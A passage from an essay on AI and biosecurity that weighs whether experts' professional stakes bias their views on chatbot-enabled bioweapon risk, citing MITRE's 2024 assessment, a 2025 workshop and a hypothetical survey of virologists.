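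Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who used to work at a high-security laboratory, made a similar distinction. He thought some of the transcripts could help skilled biologists refine a plan, because experienced attackers often struggle more with turning a virus into a weapon than with making it. Both men's doubts about AI are limited to its use by amateurs, and their worry about professionals is compatible with more spending on biodefense.

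MITRE (2024), a nonprofit contractor that runs research centers for federal agencies, drew a similar distinction earlier. It judged that chatbots were in some circumstances no more helpful to researchers than an ordinary web search, and stressed the need for tacit knowledge, but it considered the risk from specialized design tools real and potentially serious. A contractor looking for work on AI threats had little to gain from the first judgment and something to gain from the second. The first is therefore more informative, but only about the chatbots of 2024, which are long out of date.

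Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, also argued against her apparent interest when she told the 2025 workshop that much of the knowledge needed to design viruses with AI was missing. Fear of such viruses brings money and attention to biosecurity centers. But her statement also served her interest as a defender of open research, so an observer who considers only one of these interests could see it as either brave or self-serving.

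### How unusual these people are

These cases are easy to find because they are striking. A newspaper is more likely to report that a virologist supports limits on virology than that one opposes them.

More than 150 virologists signed the 2023 commentary. In *Flights from Reason*, Wain-Hobson accused them of attacking a straw man. He may have been right about that, but one virologist's dissent does not show what most virologists think. Suppose that 190 of 200 virologists oppose new rules that would restrict their work, and 10 support them. If a reporter who wants to be fair interviews two from each side, readers will see an even split, although only 5 percent of the virologists support the rules.

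Even if professional stakes strongly influenced opinions in a field, a few people would disagree with their colleagues for personal reasons. Finding ten such people among 200 is therefore compatible with widespread bias, and rules out only the crude theory that a stake determines what everyone says.

The call for data controls would allow a better test of whether stakes matter. A researcher could list everyone who attended the anniversary conference and have someone who does not know who signed judge whose work produces data in BDL-3 or BDL-4. If those scientists signed much less often than the others, after allowing for differences in training, that would be evidence that stakes matter. The result would still apply only to people who chose to attend.
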